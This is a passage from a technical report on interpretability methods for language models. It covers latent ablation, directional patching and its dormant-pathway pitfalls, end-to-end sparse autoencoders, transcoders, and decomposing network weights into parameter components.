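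They first looked for latents involved in four tasks that depend on the prompt. In the copying task, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a random sequence of words and output the word that followed it. In the labelling task, it has to match trigger words to labels given in the prompt. The other two tasks are completing rules about made-up categories and translating single words. The researchers kept latents that fired at the last position on at least 90% of a task's examples and did so consistently across different prompts. This left 4 to 78 latents for each combination of task and SAE.

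To test whether these latents mattered, they removed each set as a whole. They used only examples that the unmodified model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of the same size, with similar firing rates and strengths. The table gives accuracy after removing the selected latents, with the average for the random sets in brackets:

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
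|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Labelling | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Made-up rules | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

A Matryoshka SAE trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one. Accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, always more than with the random sets. Removing just nine TopK latents reduced accuracy on labelling to 18.4%. These effects are strong, but removing whole sets doesn't show that every latent in them is needed.

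The researchers then removed one latent at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how all the logits changed. If vᵢ is the direction of the change in context i, scaled to length one, the agreement between n contexts is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

C = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ vᵢ · vₖ, for i ≠ k

If a latent always pushes the output the same way, C is 1. If it pushes towards (1, 0) in two contexts and towards (0, 1) in a third, the three pairs have similarities of 1, 0 and 0, so C, their average, is 1/3. The researchers also checked for more complicated patterns, such as effects that always lie in the same few dimensions.

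The selected latents very rarely had effects in a consistent direction. Across the four tasks and three SAEs, the researchers made 239 selections, counting a latent once for each task it was selected for. Only 3 had effects in one direction, 3 had effects in a few dimensions, and 74 had diffuse effects. The remaining 159 fitted none of the categories.

Hoang and colleagues also examined latents that a trained mask had selected for changing a fact, such as placing Paris in Japan. Of the 10,632 latents with enough data, 25 had effects in one consistent direction. Effects in a few dimensions were more common among these latents, at 14% for the ReLU SAE and 30–36% for the other SAEs.

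A latent always adds the same direction to the activation, but later layers can turn this into different changes in the output. Hoang and colleagues give the example of a latent that helps with copying. It should raise the logit for "apple" when the model has to copy "apple", and for "car" when it has to copy "car". An output score based on one neutral prompt would probably miss a latent like this, because it could do the same job every time without favouring any particular word.

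The exact counts come from one layer of one small model and depend on the thresholds for each category, which the researchers describe as reporting choices, not universal constants. The study gives good evidence that a latent can be important for a task without working as a simple control for the output. Because most of the task latents fitted no category, it doesn't show that their effects are generally diffuse.

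### When ablation finds nothing

Ablation can also miss information that a network uses. Suppose latents A and B both fire with strength 1 on French text, and a later neuron responds whenever their sum is above 0.5. Removing either latent leaves the sum at 1, so neither ablation has an effect, even though the neuron depends on the information that both latents carry. Detecting this dependence requires removing both at once.

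Networks can also have backups that normally do nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites an experiment by McGrath and colleagues in which researchers ablated one part of a language model, and later parts became active and made up for some of its effect. An ablation may therefore change the output only slightly even when the network normally uses the ablated part.

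Removing more latents at once doesn't always change a model's behaviour more, because their effects can cancel. In the truth-probe study, removing the top 96 shared latents changed 31% of the answers. Removing all 126 changed only 10%, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the margin the other way.

The SAE itself can cause a different kind of false negative. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy network to compress 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features and dropped the other 10. A TopK SAE then learned a direction for each of the 22 with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Two of the matching latents had similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, yet neither fired on any of 500 inputs that contained its feature.

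This happens because the network had placed some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, as in the toy models of superposition described earlier. If an activation has just one number, and feature P adds +1 to it while feature Q adds −1, an SAE can learn a single latent with direction +1 for both features. The latent fires with strength 1 on P, but on Q the encoder's sum is negative, so the ReLU turns it into zero. Removing the latent therefore has no effect on Q, because the latent is already zero. But forcing the latent to −1 adds exactly what Q would have added.

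Bal found that the latent that matched feature 8 also matched feature 1, which pointed the opposite way. The latent fired every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8. To measure how targeted an intervention was, Bal divided the change in the intended output by the average change in the others. For feature 8, this ratio was 0 for ablating the latent and 310 for steering with it at a negative strength. Across two SAEs, five pairs of this kind had ablation ratios of exactly 0 and steering ratios between 143 and 310.

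Bal calls a latent read-inert for a feature if the encoder never activates it when the feature is present, and write-inert if pushing along its direction doesn't affect the feature. The five latents were read-inert but not write-inert. A monitoring system that relied on one of them firing would miss the feature, although the same latent could be used to steer it. The toy network represents the feature along the latent's direction, so the zero result for ablation reflects the SAE's encoder, not the network.

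These results come from one training run of a tiny network, so they don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. The paper's abstract gives a much higher rate, 77%, for a deliberately poor SAE. It describes these as features that had passed the 0.9 bar, but the 77% counts all 22 matches, and that SAE had recovered only about 11% of the features at that bar. In a later run, 18 of its matches passed, and 3 of those never fired. Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, with a lower bar of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, too few to estimate a rate, and one of the seven latents never fired. Researchers can easily check for this problem before ablating a latent by measuring how often it fires on inputs that contain the concept.

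### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Interventions can also create effects that don't occur when the network runs normally. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this for patching, in which researchers copy part of the activity from one run of a network into another. For example, researchers might copy one layer's activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that activation seems to carry the location.

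Researchers can also patch along a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If a is the activation in the run they are changing, a′ is the one from the other run and v is a direction of length one, the result is

a + ((a′ − a) · v) v

Makelov and colleagues show what can go wrong in a network with three hidden numbers. For an input x, the hidden numbers h₁, h₂ and h₃ are x, 0 and x. The network adds them with weights 0, 2 and 1, so its output is x. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, because its weight is 0. h₂ would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

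Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden numbers for the two inputs are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), which differ by (4, 0, 4). The patch adds (2, 2, 0), giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes

0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The patch has worked perfectly, as if this direction carried the input. But patching either h₁ or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and uses it to switch on h₂, which the network never otherwise uses. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant.

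They found similar behaviour in GPT-2 small when it completed sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, pass on which name came first. Heads in layers 7 and 8 add this information to the residual stream, and later heads read it. The feed-forward block in layer 8 plays almost no part in this.

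The researchers then used optimisation to search for directions that switch the model's answer when patched. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means the preference disappears on average, and a larger reduction means it reverses.

| Patched part | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the layer 8 feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
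| Best direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole feed-forward block slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. The block has 3,072 neurons but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions among its neurons have no effect on later layers. In the earlier example of a block that computes x², nine out of ten directions were unused in the same way.

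In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) replaced the block's weights with random ones and still found a direction with an even stronger effect, which can't have come from anything the block had learned. They also tested facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, using 40 pairs such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching one direction in a feed-forward block could change the model's answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole block did almost nothing.

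In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also show that a good direction can fail the test. In the toy network, h₃ carries the signal, but the output weights ignore part of its direction too. Removing that part leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

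The 1.8 results from leaving this vector shorter than length one. If researchers rescale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the hidden numbers become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The misleading direction also passes the test once its remaining part has length one, because the remaining part of either direction points along the output weights, (0, 2, 1). The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions when the network has only one output number. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden numbers can make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activity from separate parts of the network.

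Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2 small. They see a patch that switches only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets about 91% of them right, as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts usually share a job like this, so a single direction that removes half the preference is significant. The effect in GPT-2 small is modest, but the results with random weights and GPT-2 XL make the problem hard to dismiss. A successful patch doesn't show that the network normally carries the information along that direction.

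Training an SAE on the toy network would not favour the misleading direction, because h₂ is always 0 and including it would only add reconstruction error. The risk of finding such a direction is greater for methods that search for directions by their effect on the output, and it also applies when researchers build such effects into a dictionary's training. Strong steering carries a similar risk even with an ordinary SAE, because it can push activations to values that never occur in normal use.

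### Matching the intervention to the question

These methods are easier to compare by the question each one answers:

| Method | Question it answers | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Can a classifier read the property from the activations? | The probe can learn the task itself, and later layers may ignore the property |
| Ablating a latent | Does the output depend on what this latent adds on these inputs? | Backups, duplicate latents and latents that fail to fire |
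| Ablating a set of latents | Does the output depend on what they add together? | Effects that cancel, and members that contribute nothing |
| Steering | Can a push along this direction change the output? | Pushes far outside the normal range |
| Patching a direction | Can swapping its value between two inputs change the answer as expected? | Dormant pathways |
| Ablating a latent in many contexts | Does the latent have a consistent effect? | The choice of contexts and thresholds |

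To predict what happens if they strengthen a latent, researchers should test steering on the kind of text where they plan to use it. For monitoring, they need to know whether the latent fires when the concept is present. Ablating a latent on ordinary inputs is the most direct test of whether the network relies on it in normal use, but if the ablation has no effect, researchers should follow up by ablating groups of latents.

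None of these tests establishes by itself that a direction is a unit of the network's own computation. The evidence is stronger for Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream than for most of the other examples. The activation along it differs clearly between sentences with the two name orders, and patching it usually switches the answer, even without its disconnected part. The researchers also showed that the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to this direction, and that it affects where the later heads attend. But they already knew from an earlier study of this task which heads to examine, and nobody has that information for most latents in a large dictionary.

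## Training dictionaries on the network's output

Ablation tests a dictionary after training, so it doesn't affect what the dictionary learns. In 2024, Braun and colleagues instead trained SAEs to preserve the network's output. These end-to-end SAEs need about half as many active latents as standard SAEs to preserve GPT-2 small's predictions. However, an SAE trained this way can reach the right prediction by making the later layers compute it differently than they normally would. Researchers have since tried several other ways to add information about the computation to training, but none fully solves the problem.

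### End-to-end SAEs

An end-to-end SAE has the same encoder and dictionary as a standard SAE and differs only in its training. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run some text through the original network and record its predictions, p.
2. Run the text again. At the chosen layer, encode the activation a into latents z and decode them into the reconstruction â.
3. Put â in place of a, run the remaining layers and record the new predictions, q.
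4. Adjust the SAE to bring q closer to p with less total latent strength, leaving the network's own weights frozen.

The loss is

KL(p, q) + λ||z||₁

The training loss no longer includes the squared distance between a and â, so it doesn't penalise errors that leave the prediction unchanged. In the earlier example with y = 0.1u + 2v and room for only one part, training on the output would keep v. The network's weights are held fixed, because otherwise the dictionary would end up describing a different network. Braun and colleagues note that Tamkin and colleagues had earlier trained a similar dictionary end to end, but had to train the language model along with it to get adequate performance.

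Braun and colleagues also trained a version that has to reproduce the activations at later layers. If the SAE is at layer l of a network with L layers, the loss is

KL(p, q) + λ||z||₁ + (β / (L − l)) Σ ||âₖ − aₖ||², for k = l + 1 to L − 1

Here aₖ is the original activation at layer k, âₖ is the activation at that layer after the replacement, and β is a weight that the researchers choose. This version still has no reconstruction loss at the SAE's own layer. In this report, "downstream SAE" means this version, "pure end-to-end SAE" means the version without the extra terms, and "local SAE" means a standard SAE.

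The main experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 small and dictionaries of 46,080 latents. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 that increase the cross-entropy loss by similar amounts. A latent counts as live if it fired at least once on 500,000 tokens.

| SAE | L0 | Live latents | Loss increase | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 4 h 45 min |
| Pure end-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 11 h 20 min |
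| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 11 h 24 min |

Braun and colleagues found that, with the same number of active latents, both kinds of end-to-end SAE caused less than 45% of the loss increase that the local SAE did. Layers 2 and 10 gave similar results. Training on the output took 2 to 3.5 times as long across the three layers they tried, but giving the local SAE more compute, through a dictionary of 76,800 latents or twice as much training text, hardly improved it. They conclude that local SAEs must be learning features that aren't the most important ones for the network's performance.

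The downstream SAEs' latents were no harder to describe than the local SAEs' latents. When the two kinds of SAE had a similar L0, their automated interpretability scores didn't differ significantly. When they had a similar loss increase, the downstream SAE scored higher at layers 2 and 6.

Some of the local SAE's extra latents came from feature splitting. The local SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "overtaken by" and "Posted by", while the downstream SAE's latents in the same group each fired on "by" or "from" in a wide range of contexts. But in a group that mostly fired on the marker between documents, the downstream SAE had 48 latents and the local SAE had only two.

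### A direction with high variance and little effect

At layer 10, Braun and colleagues found a clearer case of a local SAE describing something the network hardly uses. They mapped the latents from both dictionaries, placing those with similar directions close together. One region held 593 local latents and only two downstream ones. The latents there had no obvious theme, but they all pointed away from the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most.

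This direction almost exactly matches that of the very large activations at the first position in a text. Activations along it form three groups: first positions, which lie far out; markers between documents, which lie less far out; and other tokens. The local SAE accurately reproduced an activation's value along this direction. The downstream SAE did so only at the first position, where the correlation between its input and output was 0.996, compared with 0.262 at later positions.

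To find out whether the later values matter, the researchers replaced them with values from other texts. If P projects an activation onto the direction, and a′ is an activation from a later position in another text, the replacement is

a − Pa + Pa′

This replacement changes the activation only along the direction, and the new value is one that occurs in normal use. Replacing the value at every position after the first changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change for any of the first 30 principal components.

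So the local SAE, which was trained on reconstruction, used about 2% of its live latents for a single direction. The activations vary a lot along this direction, but its exact value has very little effect on the output at most positions. The downstream SAE dropped those values and didn't learn the cluster of latents. The direction may still matter at the first position, which the test left unchanged, or on rare inputs, whose effects an average can hide.

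### The same prediction by another route

The main objection to end-to-end training is that matching the network's output doesn't require matching its computation. The later layers are frozen, but an SAE can give them activations they would never normally receive. Braun and colleagues raised this risk themselves and added the downstream terms to reduce it.

The toy network from Makelov and colleagues shows how this can happen. An input of 5 gives the hidden numbers (5, 0, 5), and adding them with weights 0, 2 and 1 gives an output of 5. An SAE that only has to match the output has several options:

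| Reconstruction | Output | Latent strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 2.5, 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 5 | about 2.24 |

All three reproduce the output, but the sparsity penalty is lowest for (0, 2, 1). Four fifths of its output comes from the second hidden number, which is always 0 in the original network. Nothing in a local SAE's training would favour using that number.

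GPT-2 small shows signs of the same problem. The pure end-to-end SAE gave final predictions as good as the local SAE's, but its activations were much further from the original ones at every later layer. Part of the difference was in length, since at layer 6, ignoring the first position, the pure SAE's reconstructions were on average 31% as long as the original activations, compared with 92% for the local SAE's.

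Later blocks rescale the residual stream before reading it, so they can partly make up for a reconstruction that is too short, but the vectors they add back don't shrink to match. A vector of length 10 is a tenth as long as an activation of length 100, but about a third as long as a reconstruction of length 31. This changes the balance between earlier and later information in the stream. Braun and colleagues also compared the activations after correcting for length. The end-to-end SAEs did much better on this comparison, but the local SAE still reproduced the activations best.

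Two runs of the pure SAE with different random seeds learned quite different latents, even though their loss and L0 were similar, so many different dictionaries seem able to produce nearly the same output. Local and downstream SAEs were much more consistent across seeds in this experiment.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested whether end-to-end training finds directions with more influence on the output. They added vectors of increasing length at layer 6, along the directions of latents that weren't active in the text, and measured the change in output by KL divergence. For SAEs with an L0 of about 30, the pure end-to-end SAE's directions had the least effect. The local SAE's directions had more effect than the downstream SAE's when the added vectors were short, but the difference shrank as the vectors got longer.

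This was the opposite of what Lee and Heimersheim expected. They suggest that the pure SAE's directions are spread more evenly through the space, so more of them lie where the network isn't sensitive. Activation length may also matter, because the pure SAE's latents normally build an activation about a third as long as the real one. Adding a vector of a given size would probably affect that shorter activation more than the full-length ones in the test. Like steering, the experiment is only weak evidence about what the network normally uses.

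Their other result fits the objection better. They lengthened each SAE's reconstruction error without changing its direction. For both kinds of end-to-end SAE, the effect on the output stayed small up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. The output is therefore insensitive to changes in these directions only over a limited range.

The downstream terms reduce this problem considerably. At later layers, the downstream SAE's errors were almost the same size as the local SAE's, and it used only about half as many active latents. If an SAE made the network compute its output in a very different way, the residual stream would be unlikely to match the original at every later layer. But the match is only about as close as the local SAE's, so smaller differences in the computation could remain.

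These terms also bring back the problem that end-to-end training was meant to solve. The residual stream can carry unused structure into later layers, so dropping a pattern that no block uses could add squared error at each one. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the downstream terms may encourage less important features. The size of this effect depends on β, which they set to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but only 0.05 at layer 10. The lower value may have made it easier for the downstream SAE at layer 10 to drop the unimportant direction.

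### Fine-tuning at the end of training

End-to-end training is slow partly because it can't use several shortcuts available to local training. A local SAE can learn from stored activations in random order, many SAEs can share the same stored data, and the language model doesn't have to run past the chosen layer. Training on KL divergence requires a full run of the model with the SAE in place and a backward pass through the later layers. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that training six SAEs on a model's middle layer this way could take up to 48 times as much compute for the activations as local training.

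Karvonen's solution is to train an SAE on reconstruction as usual and add the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. The loss for this stage is

½(||a − â||² + α KL(p, q))

and α is the squared error divided by the KL divergence, recalculated for every batch. If the squared error is 40 and the KL divergence is 0.2, α is 200, so each term contributes 20 and the total is still 40. Keeping the total on the same scale means that the sparsity penalty and other settings need little adjustment.

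This short stage removed 20–50% of the cross-entropy loss increase. On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time for SAEs with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but did worse for SAEs with 20.

Other small corrections had much of the same benefit. Adding a simple linear map after the SAE gave about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning. A rank-two change to the SAE's weights, which can adjust them in very few ways, gave more than half of that gain. Combining the linear map with fine-tuning added little. Karvonen infers that SAEs trained on reconstruction share an error that is easy to correct.

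This weakens one inference from Braun and colleagues' results. If such a small correction removes much of the excess loss, some of that loss may come from latents that are useful but slightly wrong in strength or direction, so it doesn't measure how many latents describe things the network doesn't use. The layer-10 experiment doesn't depend on this inference, since it tested the direction itself.

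Karvonen also ran tests from SAEBench. Fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs better at sparse probing and at changing one fact about something without changing others, but worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. It changed TopK SAEs' scores less, and on some of these tests in the opposite direction. SAEs trained end to end from the start did much worse on several tests, including one for feature absorption, even though their cross-entropy loss was similar. Two dictionaries can therefore preserve a model's predictions about equally well but divide up its activations very differently.

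Karvonen suggests that the lower scores might come from training on consecutive tokens, which resemble each other more than shuffled ones. Increasing the batch size from 2 to 32 during fine-tuning made little difference, but Karvonen didn't run this check for full end-to-end training. Alternatively, the latents may be closer to the model's real computation but less tidy, which would also lower their scores.

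The reconstruction term limits how much the SAE can change the way the network reaches its output. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL divergence alone, reconstruction became much worse while the model's loss stayed almost the same. But with the term included, the SAE learns mainly by reconstructing activations, so training still rewards it for representing structure that the network doesn't use.

### Using gradients to choose latents

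Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, keep the reconstruction loss but change which k latents a TopK SAE keeps. Instead of ranking latents by strength alone, their gradient SAE ranks each one by

zᵢ (1 + β |dᵢ · g|)

where zᵢ is the latent's strength, dᵢ is its direction and g is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which measures how fast the loss changes with each number in the activation. The k latents with the highest scores then fire at their ordinary strengths.

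The researchers set β to 100,000 because the gradients are very small. For example, suppose latent A has a strength of 4 and |d · g| is 0.000005, while latent B has a strength of 2 and |d · g| is 0.00004. A scores 4 × (1 + 0.5) = 6 and B scores 2 × (1 + 4) = 10. If only one latent can fire, an ordinary TopK SAE selects A because it is stronger, and the gradient SAE selects B because it scores higher. Latents that don't fire receive no training signal on that token, so over time the dictionary shifts towards directions that affect the loss.

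At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and increased the model's loss slightly less. With 32 active latents, 34% of the gradient SAEs' latents were inactive over five consecutive batches, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end SAEs. Steering with a gradient SAE's latents raised the probability of their associated tokens by more than five times as much on average, mainly because more of the latents had an effect. Human raters found gradient and TopK latents about equally interpretable, and end-to-end latents slightly less so.

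A gradient describes only very small changes. Olmo and colleagues note evidence that models can be insensitive to small changes to an activation but respond to larger ones, as in Lee and Heimersheim's experiment. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is also close to zero whenever the model gives the correct next token a probability near 100%, so latents responsible for a confident, correct prediction would get almost no boost. Finally, the gradient depends on which token comes next, so the SAE's choice of latents uses information that isn't available to the network when it makes the prediction.

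### Sparse connections across a feed-forward block

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, look at how latents at one point in the network affect latents at the next. They train two TopK SAEs together, one on the input to a feed-forward block and one on its output. Each has to reconstruct its own activations, and an added penalty favours few connections between them:

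reconstruction loss at the input + reconstruction loss at the output + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

Jᵢⱼ is how fast output latent i changes with input latent j. With 32,000 latents at each end, J has about a billion entries for every token. But only k latents are active at each end, so with k = 32 at most 1,024 entries can be nonzero, which makes the method practical. Training a pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one standard SAE.

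Fewer connections mean a simpler causal graph, so the method comes close to meeting the definition of features of the model. At layer 15 of Pythia-410M, it produced far fewer large connections than standard SAEs, with only slightly worse reconstruction and latents that were about as easy to describe. The connections were also sparser in the trained model than in a version with random weights, and the penalty increased sparsity more in the trained model. The sparsity of the connections therefore depends on training, unlike the description scores that Heap and colleagues tested on random networks.

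The derivatives in J again describe small changes, but here they predict larger ones well. When the researchers reduced an active input latent by 1, from a typical strength of 2.5, the change in an output latent was almost exactly what J predicted for 97.7% of pairs.

But sparse connections don't guarantee that the network uses the latents. In the earlier example of a layer that only rotates the plane, the input SAE could cut a circle of activations into arcs, and the output SAE could cut the rotated circle into matching arcs. Each input latent would then connect to only one or a few output latents. The method also covers only one feed-forward block at a time, so it can't account for what later layers do with the block's output.

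### What transcoders learn

A transcoder, which predicts a block's output from its input, uses one dictionary instead of two. The dictionary is much wider than the block. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), for instance, describes transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 131,072 latents, of which 128 are active on each token. A transcoder doesn't have to represent anything in the input that doesn't affect the block's output. But like a standard SAE, it is trained without accounting for how later layers would respond to its errors.

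Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found evidence that some of what transcoders learn doesn't matter for behaviour. They simplified Gemma 3 4B's feed-forward blocks by keeping only the most active neurons on each token and applying one learned matrix to the result. This reproduced the blocks' outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but it preserved the model's predictions better. Adding more learned terms improved the reconstruction without improving the predictions.

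The comparison may favour the neurons because the researchers trained the extra matrix partly on KL divergence, and Karvonen's experiments show how much a small correction of that kind can achieve. But the extra terms that improved only the reconstruction are good evidence that a block's output contains detail with little effect on predictions.

The researchers also found that many transcoder latents closely match single neurons, with similar input and output directions. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these latents made up 58–83% of all latent activations. They were also the most reproducible. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they compared transcoders with different seeds:

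| Dictionary size | Neuron-like latents with a match in the other run | Other latents with a match |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 7,600 of 8,100 | about 2,200 |
| 1 million | 10,500 of 11,500 | about 11,500 |

Shabalin and Piotrowski write that only neuron-like latents recur across seeds. This is too strong for the largest dictionary, where 11,500 of the recurring latents, about half, weren't neuron-like. Still, over 90% of the neuron-like latents in that dictionary recurred, compared with only about 1% of the others.

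The less stable latents are still meaningful. In a search for latents that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent fired on the phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Transcoders can therefore separate patterns in text that individual neurons don't, but the network itself may not treat each phrase as a unit.

### Transcoders trained end to end

Replacing every feed-forward block with a transcoder gives a replacement model, which researchers can use to trace how latents in different layers affect each other. Replacement models vary a lot in how often they agree with the original. Karvonen reported in 2025 that one well-known set matched the original's output only about half the time. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model had the same most likely token as the original 98.7% of the time on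 the study's prompts.

Training all the transcoders on the final output can increase this agreement, but it also lets them compensate for each other's errors. Suppose one block outputs 10 and the next one doubles it, giving 20. If the first transcoder outputs only 8, the second can learn to multiply by 2.5, and the result is still 20. But neither transcoder matches its block. Given the correct input, 10, the second transcoder returns 25 instead of 20.

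Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, showed that this happens in a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They trained transcoders on KL divergence in three settings. In one, each transcoder received inputs that included earlier transcoders' errors. In another, they replaced all four blocks but gave every transcoder its input from the original model. In the third, they replaced only one block at a time. A transcoder that faithfully imitates its block should do about equally well in all three.

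| Setting in training | Loss increase in the same setting | Loss increase in a different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with original inputs |
| Original inputs | 0.18 at best | about 2.9–3.5 with earlier errors |
| One block at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four replaced |

The original model's loss was 2.71, so an increase of 3 is more than enough to ruin its predictions. Transcoders trained on inputs that contained earlier errors did badly even when given correct inputs, as in the example with 10 and 25. Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the output of several later blocks, showed the same pattern. In the same study, a decomposition of the model's own weights performed much more consistently across the three settings, although the best transcoders beat it in the setting they were trained for.

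Training on the output also made the latents less reproducible, as it had for pure end-to-end SAEs. The average cosine similarity between each latent and its closest match from a run with a different seed was 0.81 for ordinary transcoders and 0.44 for those trained end to end. The researchers caution that a network may have many equally good decompositions, so agreement between seeds isn't a decisive test. The large losses in unfamiliar settings are stronger evidence that these transcoders had fitted their training objective without learning what each block does.

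These transcoders had no loss terms for the activations between layers. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used such terms to train a related kind of dictionary in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. Their adapters model only the difference that further training made to a model's feed-forward blocks. In the main example, the original is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the further-trained model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long chains of reasoning. The replacement model uses the original's feed-forward blocks with an adapter beside each one, and takes everything else from the reasoning model.

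The training combines KL divergence, reconstruction of the activations at each layer, and a bridging loss. The bridging loss runs the activation after some layer of the replacement model through the remaining layers of the reasoning model and compares the predictions. It also runs activations from the reasoning model through the remaining layers of the replacement model. In the example with two blocks, passing the first transcoder's 8 to the real second block would give 16 instead of 20, so the bridging loss would penalise the error. A model with 28 layers has 2²⁸ (about 268 million) ways of mixing original and replaced layers, but the bridging loss covers only those with a single switch between the two models.

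The adapters worked well with very few active latents. Without adapters, the replacement model's most likely token differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time. Adapters with an L0 of 0.1 reduced this to 13.6%, and those with an L0 of 10 reduced it to 9.2%. The fewer layers Hu and colleagues replaced, the closer the predictions came to the reasoning model's, which suggests that later adapters weren't compensating for errors from earlier ones.

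This doesn't show that the same training would work for complete transcoders. The original model's feed-forward blocks still do most of the computation, and the adapters don't break them into parts. Hu and colleagues found the difference between two models far easier to capture than a full block, which typically takes 20 to 200 active latents. They also train the adapters to reconstruct the activations at every layer, so an adapter can still reduce its loss by representing a difference that has no effect on the output.

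## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Dictionaries trained on a network's output still describe its activations, which depend on the input text as well as the network. The weights are the same for every input and, together with fixed functions such as ReLU, determine everything the network computes. Some of the researchers who warned about features of the activations have therefore tried to divide the weights instead. Their latest method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), split a small language model into about 10,000 active pieces and marked about 205 of them as needed at each token position.

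### The argument for weights

In the earlier network that computes x + y, an SAE may learn latents for arcs of a circle, but the network's weights are (1, 1) and contain nothing about angles. In the block that approximates x², the output weights likewise show directly what later layers read.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and tries to write it as a sum of simpler vectors, called parameter components. For example, one component might store the fact that the sky is blue, even if its weights are spread over many neurons and several layers. Removing that component should change the output on text where the network uses this fact, and on no other text.

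Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a transcoder can compute things the original block couldn't, because it replaces the block with a wider network of a different form. Parameter components only rewrite the existing weights as a sum, so any combination of them is a possible setting of the original network's weights.

Decomposing the weights avoids some misleading patterns in the data, but researchers still need a rule for choosing the pieces. A vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, most of which would explain nothing.

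### Attribution-based and stochastic decomposition

The 2025 method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits a network's weights into components. These must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank and it involves few layers.

For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the components that have the largest estimated effects and trains them to reproduce the original network's output. In some experiments, it also trains them to match some of the original network's hidden activations, because the components could otherwise produce the same output through a different computation.

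Braun and colleagues tested APD on the toy model of superposition described earlier, which compresses five features into two dimensions. Its weight matrix has five columns, one for each feature, so the true mechanisms are known. APD recovered them with only a small error, and each component contained the column for one feature. It also recovered the known mechanisms of a toy network that computes more functions than it has neurons, and of another that spreads such functions over several layers.

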